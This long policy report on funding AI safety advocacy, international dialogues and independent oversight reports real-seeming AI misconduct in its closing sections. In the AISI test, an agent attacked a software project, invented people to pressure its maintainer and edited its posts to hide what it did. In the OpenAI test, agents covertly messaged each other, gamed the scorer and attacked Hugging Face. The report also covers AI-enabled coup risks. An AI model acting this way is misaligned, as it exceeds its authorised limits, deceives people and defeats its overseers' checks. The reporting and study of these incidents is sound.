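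Green-Lowe's main complaint was that AI safety funders had no published list of criteria for most governance grants. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored every application against such a list. For instance, a program could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised. He never learned how many bills AI safety funders expected his group to edit for $2 million, or how many meetings they expected it to hold. He says that if he had known the expectations in 2023, he might have turned down the money or run the organization differently.

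Published criteria would have helped Green-Lowe plan and let outsiders criticize the funders' priorities. But they work best when the results are easy to count and useful in themselves, like apartments for people to live in. A meeting with a congressional aide may change nothing, yet a funder that gave points for meetings would get more of them. Green-Lowe says that AI governance offers little feedback on which grants succeed, which makes any scoring system hard to calibrate. He would let funders overrule a score if they explained why.

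The former employee who estimated the funding share gave a more mixed account of the closure. The group hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funding world said the group's internal problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and the former employee came to give those problems more weight.

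According to the same account, funders nonetheless set the bar too high, out of concern that a weak group could use up officials' limited attention or that a clumsy one could turn AI safety into a partisan cause. Most funders had given at least a little money to advocacy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the center more than once.

One group's closure cannot show whether funders undervalue advocacy. The center may have failed to raise money because funders undervalued advocacy, or because it was badly managed and put off even funders who liked advocacy. The former employee admits that nobody really knows how much the group achieved. A list of the advocacy proposals that funders rejected, with the reasons for each rejection, would be better evidence, but no major funder has published one.

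### State laws and federal bills

Advocacy has had its clearest successes in California and New York. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047 in 2024 after intense industry lobbying. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

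Advocacy groups had a direct part in both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, and the Secure AI Project, a small organization that works mainly on state laws, co-sponsored SB 53. It also worked closely with Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, the New York legislators behind the RAISE Act. Encode had co-sponsored the vetoed bill.

Sponsoring a bill is better evidence of influence than being mentioned in a press release, but factors other than the groups' work could also explain why SB 53 passed. After his veto, Newsom asked a panel of experts for advice, and its report favored more transparency from developers. SB 53 might still have become law without the Secure AI Project, perhaps later or with weaker terms.

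Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills passed committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. As of December 4, there were three serious proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and none was law:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive.
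- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

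The leading bills have changed a lot since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the first version of the FRONTIER Act as setting uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and no loss of state powers (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). Less than three months later, all the leading bills protected stronger state laws and included government evaluations.

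It is unclear how much credit the letter deserves. It cites several whistleblowers and a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped control, and these probably frightened legislators more than any coalition could. An election also took place in between. The groups may have helped by having proposals ready when politicians wanted them, but that contribution is hard to measure.

The executive branch may also act before Congress does. By December 4, a White House task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, which may partly meet one of the coalition's requests without a new law. Trying to persuade such a task force does not count as lobbying under the foundation rules, at least when no bill is involved, so foundations can support it more freely than advocacy aimed at Congress.

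Even in a good study, it would be hard to separate one group's influence on a bill from other influences. Suppose that bills of a certain kind pass 60 percent of the time, and that a group's support raises this to 65 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need nearly 1,500 bills with the group's support, and as many without it, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Only a handful of major AI safety bills exist. Donors to advocacy therefore have to judge whether a group's account of its influence is plausible, and rely on what legislators say about it in private.

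### Money in the 2026 elections

Election spending is easier to trace, but its lessons are not much clearer. The main spenders were super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them. An OpenAI executive and investors in the company provided much of the money for the largest AI network, Leading the Future. The main opposing network, Public First, favors regulation.

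Together the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Bores, who ran for Congress in New York and lost in June. Bores said the spending had helped draw attention to AI. He may be right, but a losing candidate would also want to believe this.

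The AI industry's money did badly in competitive general election races. The AI super PACs' biggest bet lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million and finds that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

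White also points out that these groups won every race in which their candidate was already sure to win. Their overall success rate is therefore weak evidence of their influence. Their losses are almost as hard to interpret, because many of their losing candidates were Republicans in a good year for Democrats and would probably have lost even without any AI money. As of late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, so the election was not much of a test of their influence.

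Some advisers still strongly recommend political giving. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors in the field, has estimated that gifts to politicians and PACs do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. The Bores race is a reason for caution, because a large gift can attract an even larger one from the other side, and the loss may then make legislators more afraid of the industry.

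### What could go wrong

Apart from the general worry about rich people shaping public decisions, donors can fund advocacy without the public knowing who is asking for a law. Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) group in the network, does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that the group passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Voters could see that the super PACs had received the money, but not who had originally given it. Two groups on the industry's side also keep their donors private, but had not sent money to super PACs.

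Much of the safety side's money has come from Anthropic, an AI company, which gave Public First Action $20 million with a condition that reportedly kept the gift out of the midterm races. This is industry spending rather than philanthropy, and a company's interests can differ from those of the cause. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. An advocacy group that depends on Anthropic would find it awkward to make that criticism. Funding from independent donors can let groups make it without risking their budgets. These donors can also publish their own names even when the law does not require it.

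Partisanship is a risk because federal laws usually need votes from both parties, and a law that only one party wanted may not survive the other's return to power. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October Democrats were putting forward many AI proposals of their own, and that some feared Republicans would push through a rival bill after the election. But Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for AI models that go rogue. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. The September letter's signatories included the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the progressive group Public Citizen.

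AI was going to become a political issue whether or not safety donors paid for lobbying, but donors need to consider whether a particular group makes partisan division worse. They can look at whom the group meets, who sits on its board and whether both parties still answer its calls. Concern about partisan division is also a reason to fund conservative and progressive groups separately, since each has more credibility with its own side.

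Advocacy can also harm researchers who share its funders. A company might stop showing unreleased models to a research group if the group's main donor were also paying for a campaign against the company, and officials might start to treat the group's findings as lobbying. Nobody has documented such a case among the safety testers, though the subpoenas to OpenAI's critics show that companies look at who funds whom. Some researchers accept the risk, including FAR.AI, a technical research nonprofit that signed the September letter along with the lobbying groups. Others could reduce it by keeping their staff and funding separate from any campaign.

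Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional aide has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that time is fixed, one poor meeting can use up all of it. But it may grow if a meeting goes well. Representative Bill Foster, for example, attended the center's demonstration of AI risks and later went to other AI safety events. A bad first meeting could just as easily put an aide off the subject, so the quality of an advocacy group matters more than the quality of one research team among many.

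Finally, the industry can outspend its critics. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the best-known safety groups, spent $310,000. These totals aren't directly comparable, because the companies also lobby on taxes, competition and trade, and the fund is only one group. OpenAI is a closer comparison, with lobbying spending that rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $2.99 million in 2025, almost ten times the fund's total.

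The difference matters less if each additional industry lobbyist mostly repeats what the others have said. The midterm results also suggest that heavy spending guarantees little when voters distrust the spender.

The six largest private funders may give $1.75 billion in 2026. A tenth of that would be $175 million, more than those 11 companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025. But the industry could respond by spending more, and most donors could not legally redirect their money to lobbying. Money already in a private foundation can pay for lobbying only indirectly, through general support or project grants to charities that have their own lobbying limits. A newly rich donor who puts everything into a foundation gets a large tax deduction but gives up most of the freedom to lobby, which they could preserve by keeping part of the fortune outside it.

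## Unofficial international dialogue

American law does not bind developers in Beijing, and rival governments may be unwilling to negotiate about AI or even to meet. Some donors therefore pay for experts from different countries to talk unofficially.

Diplomats sort international dialogues into tracks. In track one, officials speak for their governments. In track two, scientists, retired officials and other experts speak only for themselves. Track 1.5 mixes the two, usually with serving officials who attend in a personal capacity. The American diplomat Joseph Montville popularized the term "track two" in 1981.

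### How talks without power can matter

Supporters claim four benefits for unofficial talks, and each can fail in its own way:

- **Deniability.** An expert can float a compromise that would look weak coming from a minister, and the government can disown it if the other side reacts badly. This fails when the other side cannot tell whether the expert is testing an official idea or a personal one.
- **Continuity.** Experts can go on meeting after governments stop. But governments can also refuse visas or frighten their own citizens into staying home, and they are most likely to do so when relations are worst.
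- **Shared technical language.** Two countries that promise to report dangerous AI incidents need to mean the same thing by "incident". Scientists can work out a definition, but they may reach agreement by leaving out the disputed part.
- **A route into government.** Participants take ideas home to officials they know. This fails if they know nobody important, or if those officials have other priorities.

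Without a route into government, the other benefits stay among the participants.

### Pugwash

The best-known unofficial talks of the Cold War began in July 1957, when 22 scientists, including seven Americans and three from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist from the village, paid for the meeting.

Eaton publicly defended Soviet positions and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, and the organizers looked for other backers so that they would not seem to share his views. A donor's politics can damage a dialogue more than a laboratory, because people on both sides have to feel safe attending.

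One Pugwash idea reached national leaders quickly. In 1962 Soviet and American participants proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", that would detect secret nuclear tests by their tremors. That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered John F. Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. But the governments never agreed on inspections, and their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, which the boxes were meant to detect.

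In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives contacts like these considerable credit, including for the Soviet change of mind that led to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. He argues that a scientist with access to top Soviet leaders could change policy quickly because the system was centralized, while American scientists could reach officials easily but had to win over many of them. Skeptics answer that Soviet leaders had their own reasons for the change, such as the cost and poor performance of their missile defenses. They also question how unofficial the talks were, since Soviet delegates needed their government's approval to attend. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee portrayed the conferences as a tool of Soviet propaganda.

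Pugwash contacts also carried messages. In 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, acted for the Johnson administration in reaching North Vietnam's leaders through two French scientists from the network. The exchange lasted months but did not lead to peace talks.

### Nunn-Lugar

AI safety donors more often cite a program to secure Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons when it was breaking up in 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force whose report, by Ash Carter and others, warned that the Soviet government could lose control of the weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* quotes Nunn as saying later that the report had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators in three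 to four weeks. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

A footnote in the same article weakens the foundations' claim to credit. According to a book that Carter co-wrote, the two senators and their aides were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. Carter and the aides then stayed after the briefing to draft the bill. The foundations probably improved the law, sped up its passage or made it more likely to pass, but they did not give the senators the idea. In addition, arms control treaties already required some of the dismantling.

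In the Nunn-Lugar case, American researchers briefed American legislators, which is not track-two dialogue. The case is therefore better evidence for funding research and introducing the researchers to lawmakers than for funding meetings between rivals. Open Philanthropy cites it only as an example of how much good can come from governing a dangerous technology.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

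The closest thing to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started in 2023. The Safe AI Forum hosts the dialogues. It is a nonprofit that began inside FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Every meeting has produced a signed statement.

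| Meeting | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, including bans on AI that can copy itself, seek power or deceive its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety testing, and red lines that outsiders can verify |
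| London, April 2026 | Defenses against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse, with testing before release |

The statements have become more specific. The first mostly called for cooperation. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the London statement, which predicted that groups with minimal resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. The statement called on governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into a "legal compact" instead of relying on promises. It also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

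The known grants are small. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* quotes Open Philanthropy as recommending two grants to the host, totaling $1,167,513, for its AI policy work. Together these come to about $1.6 million over several years, less than a thousandth of what the six largest private funders may give in 2026. Other donors may have contributed, but the total suggests that money is not the main constraint. Few scientists have the respect of officials in both Washington and Beijing, and more money cannot quickly increase their number.

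### Other conversations

IDAIS belongs to what NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes as an informal network of US-China talks at think tanks and universities. Some of these talks began well before the current alarm about AI. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a track-two dialogue on AI and national security. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also convenes track-two talks, according to his biography (Singer and Munga, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). AI Safety Connect holds two gatherings a year, timed to coincide with AI summits and the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

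Governments can also organize such meetings. In May 2026 Singapore held its second international scientific exchange on AI safety. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Fudan University, Huawei and Japan's AI safety institute. A small state that both China and the United States trust may be better placed than an American foundation to host Chinese and Western scientists, especially while American politicians are suspicious of charities with Chinese contacts.

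### Paying middle powers to matter

Two private funders, the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, recently called for proposals about countries such as Singapore, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. They expect to allocate about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million (Astralis Foundation, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026). They accept that the first AI systems able to take over AI research will almost certainly come from the United States or China, but argue that other countries have influence through the chip supply chain and can test models independently or act as neutral parties who check whether others are keeping an agreement.

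Europe's AI Act supports this argument, as do the institutes that other countries have modeled on Britain's. But in September the White House asked to test new models before Britain did, which shows how quickly such influence can end.

Applications closed on October 23, and the funders promised decisions within eight weeks, by December 18. Only one of the call's five themes is about helping the great powers coordinate. An even share for that theme would be $2 million, more than all the known grants to IDAIS and its host combined. The money may not bring in new people, though, because two of the six advisers, Bengio and Robert Trager, regularly sign the IDAIS statements.

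### The interim institution that donors did not build

Harris and Deb (2024) made a more ambitious proposal in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They argued that governments would take years to set up an international AI body, so philanthropists should create one at once and hand it to the United Nations within three years.

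The organization Harris and Deb proposed would have employed 50 to 60 experts in one place. They would have helped any government writing AI rules, brought competing technical standards together, coordinated research in the public interest and planned their own replacement. Harris and Deb also wanted the staff to draft a global licensing system for AI, so that a tested version would be ready when countries chose to adopt it.

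They put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars. A gift of $30 million would have provided between $167,000 and $200,000 per expert per year, including travel and offices. That would be enough for policy specialists but tight for engineers whom AI companies also want to hire. The gift could not have paid for another item on the list, a global version of the American program that gives academics computing power.

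The proposal's main precedent was Ted Turner's 1997 pledge of $1 billion to UN causes, made while the US government was withholding its dues. Harris and Deb also pointed to the Gates Foundation, which gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–19, second only to the United States. Both donors gave to institutions that governments had already created, so neither had to persuade states to accept a new one. Harris and Deb admitted that the new body would eventually need a democratic mandate, which is why they called it interim.

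No donor appears to have founded the interim institution. The UN went ahead without it and, in July 2026, 22 months after the proposal, held its first meeting of all members devoted to AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The institution would therefore have had less than two years' head start as a forum, and hiring would have taken up some of that time. It might still have been useful to governments that needed practical help writing laws, since the UN's two-day meeting in Geneva did not draft legislation.

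### Official talks in 2026

Governments now have several official channels of their own, but each leaves out something important.

The international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, lets government testers compare methods. Its founding members included the United States and Britain but not China.

The UN includes everyone, but the United States sent only working-level representatives to the July meeting, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. It also reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank help for countries with little AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a reason to doubt that scientists can speak for governments. On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as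 Al Jazeera reported.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on November 9, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web.

US-China talks matter most, and they made more progress in 2026 than many experts expected. The two governments agreed in Beijing in May to restart talks on AI safety. On September 23, two days before their next summit ended, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) advised low expectations because earlier talks had produced little but frustration. The summit produced no AI treaty, but the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

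The US and Chinese governments use different names for their AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government confirming an "AI Dialogue". In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September President Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

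### Whether official talks replace private ones

Maintaining contact through unofficial dialogue matters less while officials are meeting, but official meetings have stopped before. The Biden administration held one formal meeting with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments did not agree to resume until May 2026. IDAIS met three times in between. A donor who withdrew after Geneva because governments were now handling the problem would have been wrong within months.

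The new agreement also creates work that outside experts can do. Someone has to decide whether an AI agent escaping from a test counts as an incident, or whether it must also damage another country's systems. The two sides need to know who calls whom, how quickly, and how much a report must reveal about the model. Experts can draft answers and rehearse an emergency without committing anyone. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for making a habit of talking before it is needed. Their employer, the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, already runs a project to build a crisis communications system. In October, experts at Brookings discussed practical ways to run the new dialogue, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper.

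Private talks are probably more useful now than when neither government wanted to hear the results. They could become less useful if the governments assign enough technical staff of their own. Too many unofficial groups could also confuse the official process by seeming to speak for it. Before paying for a meeting, a donor could ask the organizers which official on each side has agreed to read its results.

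### Who attends

Critics' claim that track two participants have no power is only partly true of IDAIS. The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* include the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research, an Anthropic researcher and staff from a Chinese state research academy. But nobody on the first four lists is identified as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose decisions matter a great deal.

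A dialogue between two countries needs access on both sides, and the weaker side limits what it can achieve. Suppose American participants have an 80 percent chance of getting an idea to someone who can act on it, and Chinese participants have a 20 percent chance. If the two chances are independent, the idea reaches both governments 16 percent of the time. Raising the American chance by ten percentage points would increase this to 18 percent, while raising the Chinese chance by ten points would increase it to 24 percent. A donor should therefore spend on whichever side has worse access, even if that side is harder for a foreign charity to help.

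The lists also support the complaint that dialogues select people who already agree. Of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement, 21 had signed at least one of the earlier ones, and three worked for the host. Familiarity helps people draft a technical text and speak frankly. But if this group accepts a red line, a government may learn little about whether its rival, or a company racing to release a model, would accept it too. Inviting more skeptics would weaken the statements but make agreement on them more informative.

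### Spying, stalling and the law

Officials can also use talks to learn about the other side. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials cite the chance to learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities as a reason for holding talks, but Beijing can learn about Washington's too. The danger depends on the subject. Explaining how to keep a model under control gives away little that a rival could use as a weapon, but explaining exactly how to test its hacking ability may give away a method of attack. The London statement partly avoids this problem by asking leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models, which they can do without sharing the tests.

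A government could also use friendly talks to delay action or to argue against sanctions and export controls. So far there is little sign that this has worked, or that meetings between scientists have softened the American or Chinese position. NPR reports that in September the Trump administration was threatening sanctions and accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, while Beijing complained of a "Cold War playbook".

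American participants face several legal risks:

- The Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments in disputes with the United States without permission. Nobody has ever been convicted under it, but opponents often invoke it.
- Export rules can treat telling a foreigner about controlled technology as an export, though they exempt published research.
- Someone who tries to influence US policy at a foreign government's request may have to register as its agent.
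- Pressing officials over the terms of a treaty that needs Senate approval can count as lobbying once negotiations begin, which uses up a charity's allowance.

Chinese participants probably face greater danger, because China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover more kinds of information. A dialogue's budget should therefore include legal advice for both sides. Public agendas also help, though they reduce deniability.

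### Evidence of influence

Most of the evidence that AI dialogues have influenced governments comes from the people who run them. IDAIS reports that its scientists met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the proposed red lines. Officials may express enthusiasm out of politeness to a Turing Award winner without changing any policy.

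One outside check is to compare what the scientists asked for with what governments later did. In the Venice statement of September 2024, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists asked for incident reporting and contingency plans. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel two years later. In the London statement, the scientists asked governments to share information about AI-assisted hacking, and Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw cybersecurity as a promising area for cooperation. But neither government has accepted the red lines that the scientists have recommended since March 2024.

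Governments thus took up the request that required the least of them, and the OpenAI breakout in July and similar incidents at other developers gave them another strong reason to do so. They could have thought of an alert system without help, since Cold War hotlines were already a model for one. Bengio and other IDAIS participants also advise governments directly, so even a policy that clearly came from one of them might not have come from an IDAIS meeting.

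Better evidence would be a draft agreement that borrows wording from a statement, or an official's on-the-record account of what a dialogue changed, like the one Nunn gave for the report on Soviet weapons. No senior official in Washington or Beijing appears to have said anything comparable about AI. Cold War historians waited decades for memoirs and archives, and they still disagree about Pugwash's influence.

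## Work that governments cannot credibly fund

Governments can replace private dialogues by holding talks of their own, but they cannot so easily replace an outside investigation of their own conduct. Readers would wonder what the investigators had left out. Whether a gap like this gives donors a lasting role depends on why the government leaves it open. There are four common reasons:

- **Legal bar:** the law forbids the government to do the work or pay for it. Lobbying is the main example in AI safety.
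- **Conflict of interest:** the government is free to pay, but it has a stake in the findings, so people have reason to distrust them.
- **No remit:** the work falls outside every department's job.
- **Backlog:** the work is some department's job, but officials have not reached it yet.

If the responsible agency would do the work with twice the budget, the work is stuck in a backlog, and donors have only a temporary role. The other reasons a government leaves work undone can last much longer. A conflict of interest lasts as long as the government has something to lose. A remit is fairly easy to change, since a minister can add or remove subjects, as the British government did when it took bias off AISI's list in 2025.

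| Work | Main reason the state leaves it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Checking AISI's own mistakes | Conflict of interest | AISI disclosed a serious one itself |
| Checking who runs ARIA | Conflict of interest | A parliamentary committee already does it |
| Research on leaders using AI to take power | Conflict of interest | Another country's government could pay |
| Investigating AI companies | Conflict of interest, partly backlog | States supervise banks that they also court |
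| Journalism about AI | Conflict of interest | Public broadcasters exist |
| Helping whistleblowers at AI companies | Backlog | Some laws already protect them |
| Helping whistleblowers inside government | Conflict of interest | Few private groups can handle state secrets |
| Research on whether AI has moral status | No remit | A government has paid for similar research on animals |

A conflict of interest reduces the credibility of good news much more than that of bad news. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a program has a serious fault, and that an honest investigation would find the fault 80 percent of the time. If the investigators report no fault, the chance that one exists falls to about 5 percent. But if they would conceal a fault half the time they found one, the same report lowers the chance only to about 13 percent. An agency that admits a fault is easier to believe, since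 it has little reason to invent evidence against itself.

### When the government's own test goes wrong

During AISI's tests in July 2026, AI agents targeted real people and organizations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the models' full capabilities.

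In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against outsiders. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

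Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. The comparison is rough, partly because faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution.

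AISI blamed itself for not reconsidering open internet access as models became more capable, and for not monitoring the runs live. The behavior began on July 25, but AISI's security team noticed it only on July 28, through a general alert about data leaving the system. The team contained it within about an hour, and AISI published its account a week later, on August 4.

That is quick and unusually frank for a government body, and it is some evidence that a state can report on its own failures. But AISI could not have relied on secrecy, because the agent had posted its code in public, a maintainer had already objected, and GitHub, which hosted the project, could see the accounts.

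AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis on October 23. Both have a stake in the explanation, because AISI would look better if the model were mostly at fault and Anthropic would look better if the test were. AISI had said in August that it also intended to have METR review the incident independently. Private money is useful here because it lets METR employ people with the skills to check a government tester without relying on that government to pay them. But METR relies on Anthropic for access to models, so it is not completely independent.

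### The chair of ARIA

The dispute over Matt Clifford, the ARIA chair who took a lobbying job at Anthropic, is about a more ordinary conflict of interest. The House of Commons letter of September 4 asked what would stop commercially valuable information from leaving ARIA, even by accident. This is a real concern because the agency sees applicants' plans before anyone else does. The letter also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusing him from particular decisions.

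Taxpayers fund the committee that sent the letter, and its chair, Chi Onwurah, belongs to the governing party. So one part of the state can investigate another without help from donors. This worked partly because the facts were already public. The committee covers all of British science policy, so it cannot spend months on one agency.

A donor could, for example, pay someone to compare ARIA's grants with Anthropic's commercial interests. This would be difficult because Parliament exempted ARIA from the freedom of information law, which lets journalists and charities demand documents from most public bodies.

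### Leaders who might misuse AI

Anyone who wants to seize control of a state has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many attempts have failed because they refused. In the 2025 paper AI-Enabled Coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in several ways:

- A leader could replace reluctant people with AI systems that obey only the leader.
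- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later adopts.
- A small group could keep the best models to itself and use them for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Recommendations include making military AI systems refuse illegal orders, sharing access to the most capable systems among several branches of government, and having inspectors look for hidden loyalties.

Governments may have a conflict of interest in funding such research, since it could warn about the people who approve its budget. The US government has paid for a great deal of work on coups and collapsing states, but mostly in other countries. The political scientist Barbara Walter, who served on a CIA-funded task force that tries to predict political instability, has said that the task force is legally barred from studying the United States.

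Governments could fund research on each other. Britain's research councils, for example, would have a smaller conflict of interest, if any, than American agencies in funding research on the American presidency. But British ministers want American companies to keep sharing their models with AISI, so they have a reason not to offer such a grant.

Private donors have a conflict of interest too. Some made their money from AI companies, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count the heads of those companies among the possible coup plotters. Donors can also fund only the research that identifies the problem. Governments have to write the rules for military AI, so the research accomplishes little unless officials or legislators act on it.

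### Who paid to investigate the Hugging Face breach

Governments find it harder to criticize companies whose investment they want. AISI also depends on the goodwill of the developers it tests. The clearest example of donors funding work that governments cannot credibly fund is the investigation of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages. Many were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

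Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research but was under contract to METR. The investigation drew on several sources of money and help:

- OpenAI paid no fee. It provided desks, data and free use of its models, worth about $400,000.
- METR's income comes largely from donors. It received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which gathers large gifts from several philanthropists, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).
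- Redwood has its $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, presents as the money behind the investigation.

Stan's account overstates the link between the grant and the investigation. The grant supports Redwood as an organization, only one of the three investigators came from there, and he worked under contract to METR. More accurately, donors had already paid for a small group of people with rare skills who could start work within days. The investigators agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29 and published on August 26. A government would have struggled to hire such people in that time, though a government body that already employed them, like AISI, could have been as quick.

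Philanthropic funding could not give the investigators control of the investigation. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact anything that was not public. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the bad behavior. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix the problem, or a later breach of its own systems. They also had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI had restricted.

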